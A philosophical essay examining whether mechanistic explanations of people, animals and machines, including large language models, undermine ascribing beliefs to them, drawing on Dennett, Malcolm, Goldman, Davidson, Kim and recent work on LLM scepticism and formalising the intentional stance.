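# Whether a mechanistic explanation of a system undermines ascribing beliefs to it, and how apparent irrationality bears on the question

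## What it means to ascribe a belief, and two reasons for doubt

To ascribe a belief to something is to say that it believes something, usually in order to explain or predict what it does. People constantly ascribe beliefs to one another, often to animals, and sometimes to machines, as when a chess player says that the program thinks its queen is in danger. People, animals and machines are also physical mechanisms, and an account of the mechanism need not mention beliefs. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether a description in terms of beliefs can be objectively correct when a mechanistic one is also available, and about how apparently irrational behaviour bears on such a description.

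Philosophers use the word "belief" more broadly than people do in everyday English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines it as taking something to be the case or regarding it as true. This requires neither faith nor reflection. Most adults believe that they have heads, though they hardly ever think about it. To desire something is to want it to be the case. Beliefs and desires are both about something, such as a head or the weather, and philosophers call this feature intentionality. In this literature, "intentional" therefore means "about something", not "on purpose", and an intentional description is an account of a system in terms of what it believes, wants and intends.

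People act on beliefs and desires together. In an example from *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025), Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one in it. If she hadn't wanted a beer, she would have stayed in her chair, and if she had thought the fridge was empty, she might have gone to the shop. A single piece of behaviour therefore never reveals a belief by itself. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made the same point in *Intentional Systems* (1971) with a man standing under a tree. His standing there indicates that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and it indicates that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. An interpreter has to find beliefs and desires that make sense together.

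Sydney's walk can also be described as a mechanism. Cells in her hypothalamus responded to a change in her blood. Activity spread through connections between neurons, including connections that had changed that morning when she unpacked the shopping. Signals from her motor cortex reached her spinal cord, muscle fibres in her legs shortened in sequence, and her body crossed the kitchen. Nobody can yet give more than fragments of such an account, but it would not need the words "thinks" or "wants". It is a mechanistic description, which is an account of a system in terms of physical or computational states and the laws or rules linking them, without mention of beliefs or aims.

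### Three ways of predicting a chess computer

Dennett related the two kinds of description by asking how a human opponent might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. He distinguished three strategies, which he called stances.

Someone predicting a chess computer's move from the physical stance starts with the machine's physical state and the energy coming in through its keys, then applies the laws of nature to work out what move it will print. This would work in principle, but it involves so many variables that Dennett called it a "pointless and herculean labor". In practice, people take the physical stance when one obvious fact settles the matter, such as the machine having no power or being full of flood water. Physical predictions still hold when a machine breaks down, since broken machines obey the same laws as working ones.

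From the design stance, the predictor ignores the materials and starts with the design, above all the program. Given the last move on the board, the predictor follows the program's instructions by hand to work out the reply. The smallest parts of the design may be strategy-generators and consequence-testers or, at a finer grain, transistors and switches. At every grain the predictor assumes that each part works, so a burnt-out component can make the prediction false. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, made the same point with an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict when it will ring by looking at the dial, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. But if the clock is pumped full of liquid helium, the dial is no longer a reliable guide, and the predictor has to use physics instead.

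Dennett judged the best chess computers of 1971 already too complex for even their designers to predict by either method. The remaining option was to take the intentional stance and treat the machine as one would treat a human opponent. The predictor considers the machine's goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), its constraints (the rules) and its information, including any misinformation, and predicts that it will make the most rational move given all of these. By "rational" Dennett meant only optimal design relative to the goals and constraints. The computer's information must be in a form that guides its choice of move, unlike the facts in an encyclopedia whose owner cannot read the language. From there, he thought, it is a small step to calling the information the computer's beliefs and the goals its desires.

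The intentional stance rests on more assumptions than the other two, so it has more ways to go wrong. Suppose a player attacks the computer's rook and predicts that the computer will move it, but it doesn't. A transistor may have failed, which would have ruined a design-stance prediction as well. Or the program may be running exactly as written but be badly designed, so that it undervalues rooks. Someone following the program line by line would then have predicted the blunder, and only the assumption of good design was mistaken. Or the machine may be working well and have found a checkmate that the player missed. Dennett also allowed for predictions that fail even when the machine works well. The predictor may misjudge the computer's goals or information, face a position with no single best move, or be the weaker player, as every human is against present-day programs.

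Dennett considered the choice of stance a practical decision. The same person can, without contradiction, take the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when improving its program, and the physical stance when repairing its hardware.

### What would make an ascription true

A successful prediction does not settle what it is for Sydney, or the computer, to have the belief. Interpretivism (also called interpretationism) is the view that a system has certain beliefs if and only if the best interpretation of its behaviour ascribes them. Curry defends a version on which to believe is to be aptly interpretable as believing. By 1981 Dennett had adopted a view of this kind, on which the best interpretation is the one that predicts best. The American philosopher Donald Davidson developed his version by asking how an interpreter could work out a stranger's language and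 beliefs together, from scratch.

Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, states the idea precisely: a subject believes that *p* if and only if an ideal interpreter with the right information would ascribe to the subject the belief that *p*. That information cannot include what the subject believes, or the formula would be empty, so the interpreter has to work out the beliefs from the subject's movements, sounds and surroundings. A subject can have beliefs even if nobody is actually interpreting it. The formula also need not make belief a matter of taste, because an ordinary observer who disagrees with the ideal interpreter can be wrong.

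Representational realism is the view that having a belief requires an internal state that carries its content and plays the right causal role. On this view, Sydney believes that there is beer in the fridge only if something in her head represents beer in the fridge and is apt to guide what she does. Its best-known defender, Jerry Fodor, held that these representations are sentences in an inner "language of thought". *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) lists his conditions for a psychological theory to count as positing beliefs and desires: the states it posits must be assessable for truth or satisfaction, they must have causal powers, and the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of the representational picture.

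An imaginary case from the same encyclopedia shows the difference. A being called Rudolfo arrives by spacecraft and settles into American life as a tax lawyer, football fan and party activist, with behavioral dispositions that are normal by human standards. An interpretivist can already say that Rudolfo believes tax returns are due on April 15. A representational realist needs to know what is inside him first, though they may well think it likely that anything able to live like that contains suitable representations. For ordinary people, the two views will mostly agree about who believes what. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) observe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that nearly every theory explains belief and desire by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. The two views disagree about which of these a belief consists in.

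### The doubt from mechanism and the doubt from irrationality

Dennett called it a dogma of the physical sciences that the physical stance always works in principle, and this applies to Sydney's brain as much as to an alarm clock. If the dogma is true, every movement she makes has an explanation that mentions no beliefs. For a computer, such an explanation can often be given in practice, since the program and circuit diagram may be available. Describing the system as having beliefs then looks optional, a short cut for observers who cannot follow the mechanism.

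A householder may say that a thermostat thinks the room is too cold, but an engineer who understands the device doesn't need to. Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, extended this point to humans in an objection to Dennett. He imagined Martians who find humans as simple as engineers find thermostats, and who predict human behaviour particle by particle. If we ascribe beliefs only because we can't make such predictions ourselves, then whether Sydney has beliefs depends on how clever her observer is, and is hardly an objective fact about her. Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing real patterns in what people do.

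The doubt is missing a premise. A street map of Paris is optional for someone who has a complete satellite image of the city, but the map is still correct. To conclude that belief ascriptions are false because they are optional, one must also assume that whatever the fullest explanation leaves out isn't real.

The doubt from irrationality comes instead from what we must assume to predict behaviour from beliefs and desires. Dennett gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat at the hole on the left and cheese at the hole on the right. Everyone knows which way the mouse will go, he pointed out, even without having studied mice. The prediction relies on the mouse's beliefs about the cat and the cheese and its desires to eat and to stay alive, but also on the mouse putting these together, concluding that it should not go left because a cat is there and that makes the left a bad place to go.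 Without the assumption that the mouse takes such steps, the same beliefs and desires are compatible with its walking up to the cat, so they no longer predict anything. The behaviour is no longer evidence for them either, since any belief would now fit any behaviour. Philosophers dispute how much rationality an interpreter has to assume, and why, but if some is required, irrational behaviour takes away part of what supported the ascription.

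Error alone does not cast doubt on ascribing a belief. A mouse that runs to a piece of plastic cheese is acting sensibly on a false belief. Doubt arises in cases like one Dennett heard about from a colleague, a biologist. A man telephoned the biologist from a bar to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds. When told that they are not, he swore and hung up. He had apparently bet money that they are, but Dennett thought people would need some further explanation before they accepted that he really believed it.

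The two doubts combine when behaviour stops making sense. Suppose Sydney opens the fridge, sees no beer, shuts it, and then does the same thing forty times. An onlooker will first try to repair the intentional description: perhaps she is testing the door, or playing a joke on someone. According to Dennett, people usually revise their view of what another person knows or wants before they question that person's rationality. When no revision helps, the onlooker stops asking what Sydney thinks and starts asking about seizures and drugs. Dennett says that as the imperfections mount up, intentional predictions become more cumbersome and less definite, until the predictor gives up the assumption of rationality and adopts the design stance. With enough damage the design stance fails too, much as nobody can draw the wiring diagram of a half-melted amplifier.

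The onlooker could have appealed to a mechanism all along, and it explains the one sensible trip as well as the forty trips. I think most interpreters would still find it hasty to conclude that the belief description was only a placeholder, usable while the behaviour stayed orderly. When a chess computer freezes, its owner calls a repairer, but nobody infers that whoever played it yesterday was wrong to take its threats on the board seriously.

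### Useful, true, and the only one that fits

People who argue about belief ascriptions often fail to distinguish whether an ascription is useful, whether it is true, and whether it is the only one that fits.

An ascription can be useful without being true. An electrician explaining how to protect a water pump from lightning once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground, but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. The advice was sound, though hardly anyone would take the part about wanting literally. Instrumentalists hold that ascribing beliefs to people is also a useful tool, and that there are either no definite facts about what anyone really believes or only facts of a less robust kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the milder position with the equator. No red stripe runs through the Congo, but it can still be true that a country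 lies on the equator. Eliminativists go further and deny that beliefs exist, as chemists now deny the existence of phlogiston, the substance their predecessors thought burning things gave off.

Dennett first treated ascribing beliefs as useful and later as true. In 1971 he defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and he declined to add that it really has them. Byrne finds hints in that paper that assuming the system has beliefs is convenient but, strictly speaking, mistaken. Ten years later Dennett was arguing that anything whose behaviour can be predicted well in this way is a believer in the fullest sense. Mölder, in *Belief*, a recent defence of interpretivism, separates realism about talk of beliefs from realism about beliefs as entities, so one can accept that "Sydney believes there is beer in the fridge"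 is true and deny that any particular thing in her head is that belief.

As for uniqueness, Sydney's walk, taken alone, fits a belief about lemonade and a wish for lemonade as well as it fits a belief about beer and a wish for beer. Further behaviour usually breaks such ties. Dennett and Davidson both thought that sometimes it would not, and that there might then be no fact about which of two rival sets of beliefs the person had, which philosophers call indeterminacy. Dennett did not think this made belief subjective, because it can be an objective fact that two interpretations do equally well. He also expected ties between radically different interpretations to be negligible in practice for creatures as complicated as human beings.

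A mechanistic explanation raises doubt about whether belief ascriptions are true, not whether they are useful. Irrational behaviour first casts doubt on their usefulness, because predictions based on them fail. It then casts doubt on their uniqueness, because an interpreter can attribute a strange act to a strange belief, a strange desire or a slip.

Philosophers disagree about whether a believer must be conscious. Dennett kept consciousness out of his definition of an intentional system, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find no necessary link between belief and conscious experience in most theories. They argue that people could plausibly know that visiting aliens had beliefs while remaining unsure whether the aliens experienced anything. Smithies, in *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, argues instead that to believe something is to feel convinced of it or to be disposed to feel convinced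 of it. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief*, treats conscious experience as one part of the pattern that makes up believing, and writes "belief" with an asterisk for the rest of the pattern. Both doubts arise even for belief in this reduced sense, so neither depends on a theory of consciousness.

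## Whether a complete mechanistic explanation leaves beliefs with nothing to explain

The argument that there are no beliefs because a mechanistic explanation doesn't need to mention them requires another premise. The philosopher Norman Malcolm supplied one in *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968). He argued that if physical causes are enough for everything a person's body does, then beliefs and desires do nothing, and that states that did nothing would not be beliefs and desires. People who say that a language model can't believe anything because it is only predicting the next word often rely on a similar idea.

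### Malcolm's man on the ladder

Malcolm imagined a complete science of the nervous system that could explain and predict every movement of the human body, except those caused by an outside push or pull. Each of its laws would link a neural state to a movement, so that any organism with the right structure makes the movement whenever it is in that state. The laws would not mention purposes. Malcolm called the view that some theory like this is true "mechanism".

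Suppose the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof and he climbs a ladder to fetch it. Most people would say that he climbed because he wanted his hat and believed he had to climb to get it. Malcolm argued that this explanation and the neural one cannot both be true of the same climb. In outline, his argument was:

1. If mechanism is true, the man's neural states are sufficient for every movement he makes on the ladder.
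2. If they are sufficient, he would have made the same movements even if he hadn't wanted his hat.
3. If he would have made them anyway, he did not make them because he wanted his hat.
4. The same goes for all human movements, so if mechanism is true, nobody ever moves because of what they want, intend or believe.
5. Creatures whose wants and intentions never affected their behaviour would not have wants and intentions.
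6. So if mechanism is true, nobody wants, intends or believes anything.

Step 5 depends on what the words mean. Malcolm said that if a man believes he must climb a ladder to get his hat, has nothing holding him back, such as a fear of heights, and still doesn't climb, then he doesn't really want the hat. Malcolm thought this was true by definition, whereas a law linking a neural state to a movement could have turned out false. He concluded that neural laws could never be more basic than the everyday principle that people do what they believe they must to get what they want, if nothing holds them back. A law about starved cells, by contrast, is more basic than the rule that people who go without food get hungry. He also concluded that neuroscience could never refute the everyday principle, and could at worst show that it applies to nobody, much as "unicorns have one horn" applies to nothing.

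To support the middle steps, Malcolm described a man who seems to open a door by turning its knob. A hidden electric device opened the door, and turning the knob had no effect on the device, so the man did not open the door. If a second device turned the knob, independently of his hand, then he did not turn the knob either. He can still say that he moved his hand, until the neural theory provides a complete cause of that movement too.

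Malcolm also argued that any assertion of mechanism would be a counterexample to it, because to assert something is to utter a sentence intentionally, and if mechanism is true nobody does anything intentionally. The theory itself contains no contradiction, and he compared asserting it with saying "I am unconscious". People can't truthfully say that they are unconscious, though others can truthfully say it of them. But nobody can consistently assert that mechanism is true of everyone. Nor could anyone hold it on rational grounds, because saying something for a reason is also intentional.

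This second argument adds little to the first, because asserting mechanism is paradoxical only if step 6 is correct. It is also unlikely to move someone who accepts step 6. The eliminativist Paul Churchland (1981) compared such objections to a believer in vital spirits telling critics that they would be dead if they were right. Malcolm granted that the paradoxes do not show that mechanism is false. In a postscript he admitted that he had not really proved that the two kinds of explanation are incompatible, and he hoped to provoke a convincing defence of the opposite view.

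### Whether sufficient causes make desires unnecessary

Alvin Goldman, another American philosopher, replied almost at once, as Jaegwon Kim (1989) recounts in *Mechanism, Purpose, and Explanatory Exclusion*. Goldman accepted that a desire causes an action only if the person would not have acted without it, leaving aside cases where two causes are each enough on their own. He rejected step 2. Whether the man would have climbed without wanting his hat depends on what his brain would have been like if he hadn't wanted it. Douglas Long notes in *Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds* that Goldman, in a book published in 1970, appealed to possible laws of nature linking a person's wants to neural states. If there are such laws, the man would have been in a different neural state without the want, and would presumably have stayed on the ground.

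I think Goldman was right about step 2, which fails even in cases that don't involve beliefs and desires. Suppose the state of the man's brain at noon is enough to produce a certain pattern in his motor cortex a second later, and this pattern is enough to lift his foot onto the first rung. The noon state is then enough to lift the foot. By the reasoning in step 2, the foot would have gone up whatever the motor cortex did, so the motor cortex played no part in lifting it. That is absurd, because the noon state lifts the foot by way of the motor cortex.

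Long finds the same gap in Malcolm's door example. Discovering an electric device shows that the man did not open the door only if one also discovers that his movements had no causal connection with the device. If turning the knob had switched the device on, he would have opened the door by means of it. Malcolm stipulated that the devices ran independently of the man, but a complete neural theory does not imply that the nerves in his arm work independently of his wanting his hat.

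Malcolm had anticipated part of this. He considered the suggestion that a neural state causes both the climbing and the intention to climb, and objected that the link between the intention and the climbing would then be contingent. The same neural state could have accompanied an intention *not* to climb, and there could have been people who always did the opposite of what they intended. Goldman's laws seem open to the same objection if they are contingent.

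Functionalists reply that a neural state counts as wanting the hat because of what it tends to do, such as getting the person to the hat when combined with suitable beliefs. A state that always kept people off ladders could not then be an intention to climb one. It is true by definition that poison harms people who take enough of it, yet chemists can explain why arsenic is a poison and how it killed a particular person. In the same way, Malcolm's principle can be true by definition while neuroscientists explain why it applies to the man on the ladder. Long points out that a physicalist also doesn't have to find one neural condition shared by everyone who wants a hat.

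Goldman showed that a complete neural theory would not refute explanations in terms of wants, but he needed more than correlation to show that wants cause anything. A falling barometer reliably precedes a storm, and if it hadn't fallen there would probably have been no storm, but barometers don't cause storms. Laws linking wants to neural states could likewise hold even if wants caused nothing. In *Mechanism and Rationality*, a master's thesis defending Malcolm's side, Williamson (1988) objects that Goldman's view leads to epiphenomenalism, on which mental states accompany what the body does without causing any of it.

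### Dennett on the displacement principle

Dennett argued in *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973, reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982) that people found Malcolm's conclusion plausible because they had been looking at the wrong features of certain examples. In one example, a man seems to give somebody a well-aimed kick, but a doctor shows that an epileptic discharge in the man's brain contracted his leg muscles. In another, a man never says the word "father". A psychoanalyst suggests unconscious hatred and a layman suspects a bet, but both explanations fail when a neurosurgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre of the man's brain.

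Some philosophers conclude from cases like these that a mechanistic explanation of a movement makes any explanation in terms of beliefs and desires false. This can be called the displacement principle. Dennett rejected it. He observed that people mostly look for physical explanations when something has broken down, so they come to associate such explanations with breakdown.

Dennett illustrated this with a desk calculator. Someone who wants to know whether it will give 108 for 18 times 6 can do the multiplication themselves. If the owner has just dropped it, the person asking has to examine the parts instead, without assuming either that it works or that it is broken. If the examination shows that the circuits must produce 108, that is still the right answer. Dennett thought that the causes of a human response likewise don't make it any less rational.

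The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that behaviour is rational only if a relevant consideration could change it, and that a set of sufficient causes operating independently of the agent's deliberation would rule this out. Dennett thought MacIntyre had no right to assume that the causes operate independently of deliberation. Arguments set air waves in motion, move eardrums and change brains. If somebody had argued with the man at the foot of the ladder, the causes of his next movement would have been different. Dennett contrasted this with creeping up behind someone and yelling "flinch, please!" The person flinches, but not because they were asked to. The shout causes the flinch through what Dennett called a short circuit, without working as information.

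Offering the man who never says "father" a large sum to say it would distinguish between the explanations of his silence. He might weigh the offer against his stake if he had made a bet, but the offer would make no difference if he had the lesion. In either case his brain causes everything he does, and a complete neuroscience would explain his hesitation over the bet as well as his silence from the lesion. The lesion rules out the psychological explanations because it makes his silence insensitive to reasons.

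Dennett applied this to responsibility by imagining that a surgeon gives a man called Tom the false belief that he has an older brother in Cleveland. In one version, somebody asks for the brother's name and Tom is baffled. He remembers that he was an only child, and the belief disappears. In another, the surgeon has implanted a network of false memories, so Tom can answer every question about a brother called Sam. In a third, Tom insists both that he is an only child and that he has an older brother.

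Dennett would hold the first Tom responsible for acting rashly on the belief, because Tom should have checked it. He would excuse the third as insane. For the second, he would ask whether Tom's rationality was intact and whether reasonable checking would have exposed the fraud. A surgeon caused the belief in all three versions, so that fact can't explain the different verdicts. Tom has an excuse only if he can't assess the belief or couldn't reasonably have discovered the fraud. Dennett also denied that anyone can simply implant a belief, because he thought a state is a belief only if the person accepts it alongside their other beliefs.

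Dennett granted that any finite mechanism, including a human being, would be rigid somewhere. His example, taken from Dean Wooldridge, is a *Sphex* wasp that leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance of her burrow while she inspects the inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, and in one trial she did this forty times. Dennett said it is fair to call the wasp's behaviour merely mechanical, but that the word "merely" has little force when the explanation of someone's behaviour fills twenty volumes.

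Williamson replies that adding detail changes nothing, because a longer list of physical causes leaves no more room for reasons than a short one. He is right that length alone doesn't matter. But a detailed mechanism can include ways for new information to change what the person does, which the lesion and the epileptic discharge lack. A particular mechanism can therefore count against ascribing a belief, but only because of how it works.

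As he had in 1971, Dennett left open whether these systems really have beliefs. He showed that mechanistic and intentional explanations can coexist, but not that beliefs cause anything.

### Identity and exclusion

Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), argued that beliefs and desires make things happen. He started from three claims: some mental events cause physical ones; causes and effects always fall under strict laws; and no strict laws connect mental descriptions to anything. He defended the third by saying that we ascribe beliefs partly by making sense of the person as rational, and that physics has no counterpart to this. It follows that a mental event that causes a movement must also have a physical description under which a strict law covers it, and so must be a physical event. When the man comes to want his hat, that event causes him to climb because it is an event in his brain, though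 the same kind of want might be a different kind of brain event in somebody else. The mental cause and the neural cause are the same event, so they cannot compete.

The usual objection is that Davidson showed how a mental event can be a cause, but not how its being mental makes any difference. In Fred Dretske's example, a soprano's singing shatters a glass. The sounds mean something, but their meaning has nothing to do with the shattering. If the laws that matter are physical, the event in the man's brain might likewise cause his climb, and the fact that it is a desire for a hat might be as irrelevant as the meaning of the soprano's words. Davidson answered that events cause other events however anyone describes them, so it makes no sense to ask which description did the causing. Many critics, including Williamson, thought this answer evaded the problem. People who say that the man climbed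 because he wanted his hat do seem to mean that the event's being a desire for his hat made a difference.

Kim's principle of explanatory exclusion is that no event can have more than one complete and independent explanation. He did not at first draw Malcolm's conclusion from it. He reasoned that if a want moves the body through a chain of neural events, its power to do so depends on the neural event that accompanies it. The explanation that cites the want is then not independent of the neural one, so the principle allows both.

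Kim later became stricter about causes, as Moore (2016) describes in *Explanatory Exclusion and Mental Explanation*. Suppose that a neural state is sufficient for the climb, that wanting the hat depends on the neural state but is distinct from it, and that the climb does not have two sufficient causes, as the death of a man hit by two fatal bullets at once does. Then the want does not cause the climb. Liu (2001) points out that this would be a problem for psychology as a science too, since psychologists explain behaviour by states such as wants.

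The assumption about two causes is the weakest part of this argument. The two bullets are a coincidence because either could have arrived without the other. If wanting the hat depends on the neural state, there is no coincidence. Beakley notes in *Kim on Causal Exclusion* that Kim relied heavily on the idea of a "complete, independent" explanation but admitted that he had no account of it.

Stephen Yablo (1992) gave perhaps the best argument that the less detailed cause can be the right one to cite. A pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's scarlet color was enough to make it peck, but it would have pecked at crimson too, so it is better to say that it pecked because the triangle was red. Similarly, the man would have climbed if a few thousand of his neurons had fired slightly differently, but not if he had stopped wanting his hat.

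Kim's argument also seems to apply to much more than minds. The electrical state of a chess computer is sufficient for its next move, but few people conclude that its program has no influence on how it plays. Kim answered by reducing such higher-level properties to the physical ones that play their role. By 2005 he thought this worked for beliefs and desires, though not for the felt qualities of experience. On that view, the exclusion argument gives no reason to deny that people have beliefs. Other defenders of the principle also keep explanations in terms of beliefs. In *Causas excludentes*, Fuhrmann and Mendonça argue that a mental property can be relevant to explaining a physical event without being causally relevant to it.

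### "It is just predicting the next token"

*Malcolm's Argument*, a set of philosophy course notes, extends the reasoning to machines. Everything a machine does has an explanation equivalent to a neural one, so if Malcolm was right, no machine acts on beliefs and goals. Critics of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now argue similarly. These models compute how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next in a text, add one to the text, and repeat. The critics call this "just autocomplete" and conclude that the models don't understand or believe anything.

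In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call people who argue this way "Just an X" sceptics. These sceptics show that a language model is an autocomplete system, then add "just" without argument. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player, and a van Gogh consists of pigments in oil but is also a work of art.

Cappelen and Dever consider a stronger version of the sceptic's argument, which adds that text prediction fully explains everything the model does. They reply that nobody knows how to show this, and that the claim begs the question anyway. If "everything the model does" includes understanding and answering questions, the sceptic has conceded that the model does these things. Otherwise, the sceptic has assumed that it can't.

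I find this last reply too quick. A sceptic can, without begging the question, describe the model's output as strings of characters and ask whether anyone needs beliefs to explain them, just as Malcolm described the climb as a series of movements. The sceptic's mistake is to assume that a complete explanation of the strings would show that there are no beliefs, and Goldman's reply applies to that assumption too.

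Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine such arguments in more detail. They call an argument "etiological" if it uses the causes of a model's behaviour, either its training or its inner workings, to undermine claims that it has mental states. Some of these are superfluity arguments, which hold that the causes already explain the behaviour, so there is no need to add beliefs. Others are exclusion arguments (not in Kim's sense), which hold that a model lacks something that a mental state requires, such as a body or a history of communicating with others.

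Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a superfluity argument succeeds only if the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the mechanistic one is better. Critics rarely show that the explanations compete. Most people accept that a human action can have both a psychological and a neural explanation. Anyone who thinks that matrix multiplication rules out a language model's having beliefs must therefore either say the same about neurons and human beliefs or explain the difference. Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge that Kim-style arguments could lead someone to think the explanations compete in humans too. They reply that many philosophers would rather accept that actions have two sufficient causes than deny that wanting something can make a person reach for it.

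Describing how a model was trained also doesn't show that a mechanistic explanation competes with one that cites beliefs. A model that correctly continues "2 + 2 =" completes an arithmetic task, and one that correctly continues "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" completes a logical one. Even if we know that developers trained the model to predict the next token, we don't yet know how it does so. It might have memorised the answers, or it might have learned to add and to reason.

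Critics usually argue that the mechanistic explanation is better because it is simpler, since it does without beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that simplicity decides between explanations only when they are otherwise equal. "It multiplies matrices" would be true whatever the model wrote, so it doesn't help anyone predict what the model will write. Suppose a model passes a Sally-Anne test. It is told that Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and that Anne then moves the marble to a box, and it says that Sally will look in the basket. If the model can keep track of what people believe, it should also do well on other tasks of this kind, which researchers can check.

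This reply works against slogans, but it would be less effective against a detailed account of a particular model's circuits. Such an account might predict the model's answers, including its strange mistakes, better than any ascription of beliefs could. The critic would then have the explanation that predicts better, but would still have to show that it competes with the explanation in terms of beliefs.

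Grzankowski and colleagues think that reports of conscious experience may be an exception. Models learn from text full of such reports, which plausibly explains why they produce them whether or not they experience anything. The text is also full of ordinary assertions, but belief differs from experience because, on many accounts, having a belief largely consists in storing information and using it appropriately in what one says, infers and does. If a model's training explains how it comes to do this, that may also explain how the model acquired a belief, whereas producing a report of pain is not even part of being in pain.

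Exclusion arguments face other difficulties. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that text from language models has no communicative intent behind it, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that in learning to predict what people write, a model might learn to represent what they have in mind. The general form of the argument is valid, because if belief requires a certain history and a system lacks it, the system has no beliefs, but whether belief requires such a history is disputed.

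In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro lists signs that someone may have decided in advance that a system can't be intelligent. One is objecting to how the system works rather than to what it does. He accepts that a single such objection can be sound, but is suspicious when people use them wholesale.

### The best case for incompatibility

Incompatibilists have a better argument than step 2. When we say that the man climbed because he believed his hat was on the roof, we mean that what he believed made a difference. But his neurons respond only to the voltages and chemicals that reach them, and would respond in the same way if those signals had been about something else, or about nothing. So even if the belief is a brain state that causes the climb, the fact that it is *about the hat* seems to make no difference to whether he climbs. That could be true even if Goldman's laws, Davidson's identity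 and Dennett's successful predictions all hold. Williamson charges more generally that compatibilists can only reconcile mechanism with action by denying that our mental lives affect how our bodies behave.

A defender of belief can extend Yablo's point. If the wind had blown the hat into the garden and the man had seen it land, he would have believed something different and walked to the garden. Many different patterns of neural firing would have sent him up the ladder, and they all carry the information that the hat is on the roof. So the content of his belief makes a difference to where he goes, even though no single neuron responds to it. People who think a cause is whatever makes a difference can accept this argument. Those who think a cause must produce its effect, as one billiard ball moves another, will say that the argument only describes a pattern across many possible climbs, and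 that the content does nothing to cause this one. I find the first view more plausible, partly because the second also makes it hard to see how a chess program could affect a move, but philosophers have not settled the matter.

Incompatibilists who still want to ascribe beliefs to people also have to explain how human action works. Williamson proposes that physical causes leave some movements undetermined, and that something like the agent causes them instead. Long argues that such gaps would be poor evidence of an agent. If someone's movements began with brain events that had no connection to their perceptions, memories and desires, we would have reason to doubt that the person controlled those movements. Long therefore expects a complete physiological account to support the view that people act for reasons.

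### Which inferences survive

The fact that a system has a mechanism doesn't show that it lacks beliefs. Even if the mechanism is sufficient for the behaviour, it doesn't follow that beliefs are unnecessary, unless one can also show that the mechanism would have produced the behaviour without them. If beliefs had to move the body independently of any physical cause, and physical causes were complete, then nobody would have beliefs. This is a good objection to the view that a non-physical mind steers the body, but neither interpretivists nor representational realists need to think of belief in that way.

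Details of a mechanism can also show that no belief lay behind a particular behaviour, as the lesion did for the man who never said "father". In other cases they only remove evidence for a belief. A caller who realises that "your call is important to us" is a recording loses that reason to think anybody at the company cares, though somebody still might. Similarly, finding that a language model had memorised a particular answer could remove that answer as evidence of a belief. Knowing only that the model predicts tokens would not, because it does that whether it memorised the answer or worked it out.

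A simple enough mechanism may also leave beliefs with nothing to explain. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, considers a thermostat that keeps a room near 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, and this single physical account explains everything that talk of its goal would. It seems reasonable to drop talk of goals and beliefs here, whether or not one calls it false. The man on the ladder, by contrast, might have used a pole to get his hat down or asked a neighbour to fetch it, and these would have involved quite different movements. His wants and beliefs explain why these and climbing the ladder would all have been ways of doing the same thing.

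## What could make a belief ascription objectively correct

The man on the ladder wanted his hat and believed that it was on the roof. An interpreter could instead say that he wanted to stay alive and believed a bomb would go off unless he climbed at exactly that speed and gripped each rung exactly where he did. This also fits everything he did. If an interpreter can always invent beliefs that fit, fitting the behaviour isn't enough to make an ascription correct.

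Dennett met the same problem in *True Believers*, which he gave as a lecture. He said one could treat the lectern as a rational agent that believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. Treating it this way correctly predicts that it will keep still. Dennett admitted that if this made the lectern an intentional system, then anything was one.

### Every system fits some beliefs and aims

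McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, formalise this worry mathematically. They describe a system by its policy, which gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of sensor readings and actions. The policy includes how the system would behave in situations that never arise, but leaves out the system's internal workings.

The interpreter then imagines an environment that receives the system's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step, the environment may also produce a success signal, which the system cannot detect. The imagined environment stands for what the system believes about its surroundings, and the success signal stands for what the system wants. Neither has to match the real surroundings, since beliefs can be false.

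To test the ascription, the interpreter works out how likely the system's policy is to succeed at least once in the imagined environment. If no other policy is more likely to do so, the system's policy is optimal there, and McGregor and colleagues call the ascription permissible. The system then acts as an ideally rational agent with those beliefs and that aim would.

A thermostat has two readings, "cold" and "warm", and turns a boiler on after the first and off after the second. Suppose the boiler heats the room, the room cools when the boiler is off, and an inspector will visit once, at an unpredictable time. The thermostat succeeds if the inspector finds the room comfortable. If its policy is the best one for this, an interpreter may say that it believes the boiler heats the room and wants the room to be comfortable. But an interpreter may also say that it believes the boiler *cools* the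 room and the room heats up by itself, and that it wants the inspector to be miserable. A third interpretation is that it believes it is filling a water tank, with "cold" meaning that the water is low.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that the problem is general. One of their imagined environments, "doom", gives every policy zero chance of success, so every policy is optimal there. Any behaviour is therefore fully rational for a system that believes its situation is hopeless. So every system has at least one permissible interpretation, and most have many of very different kinds.

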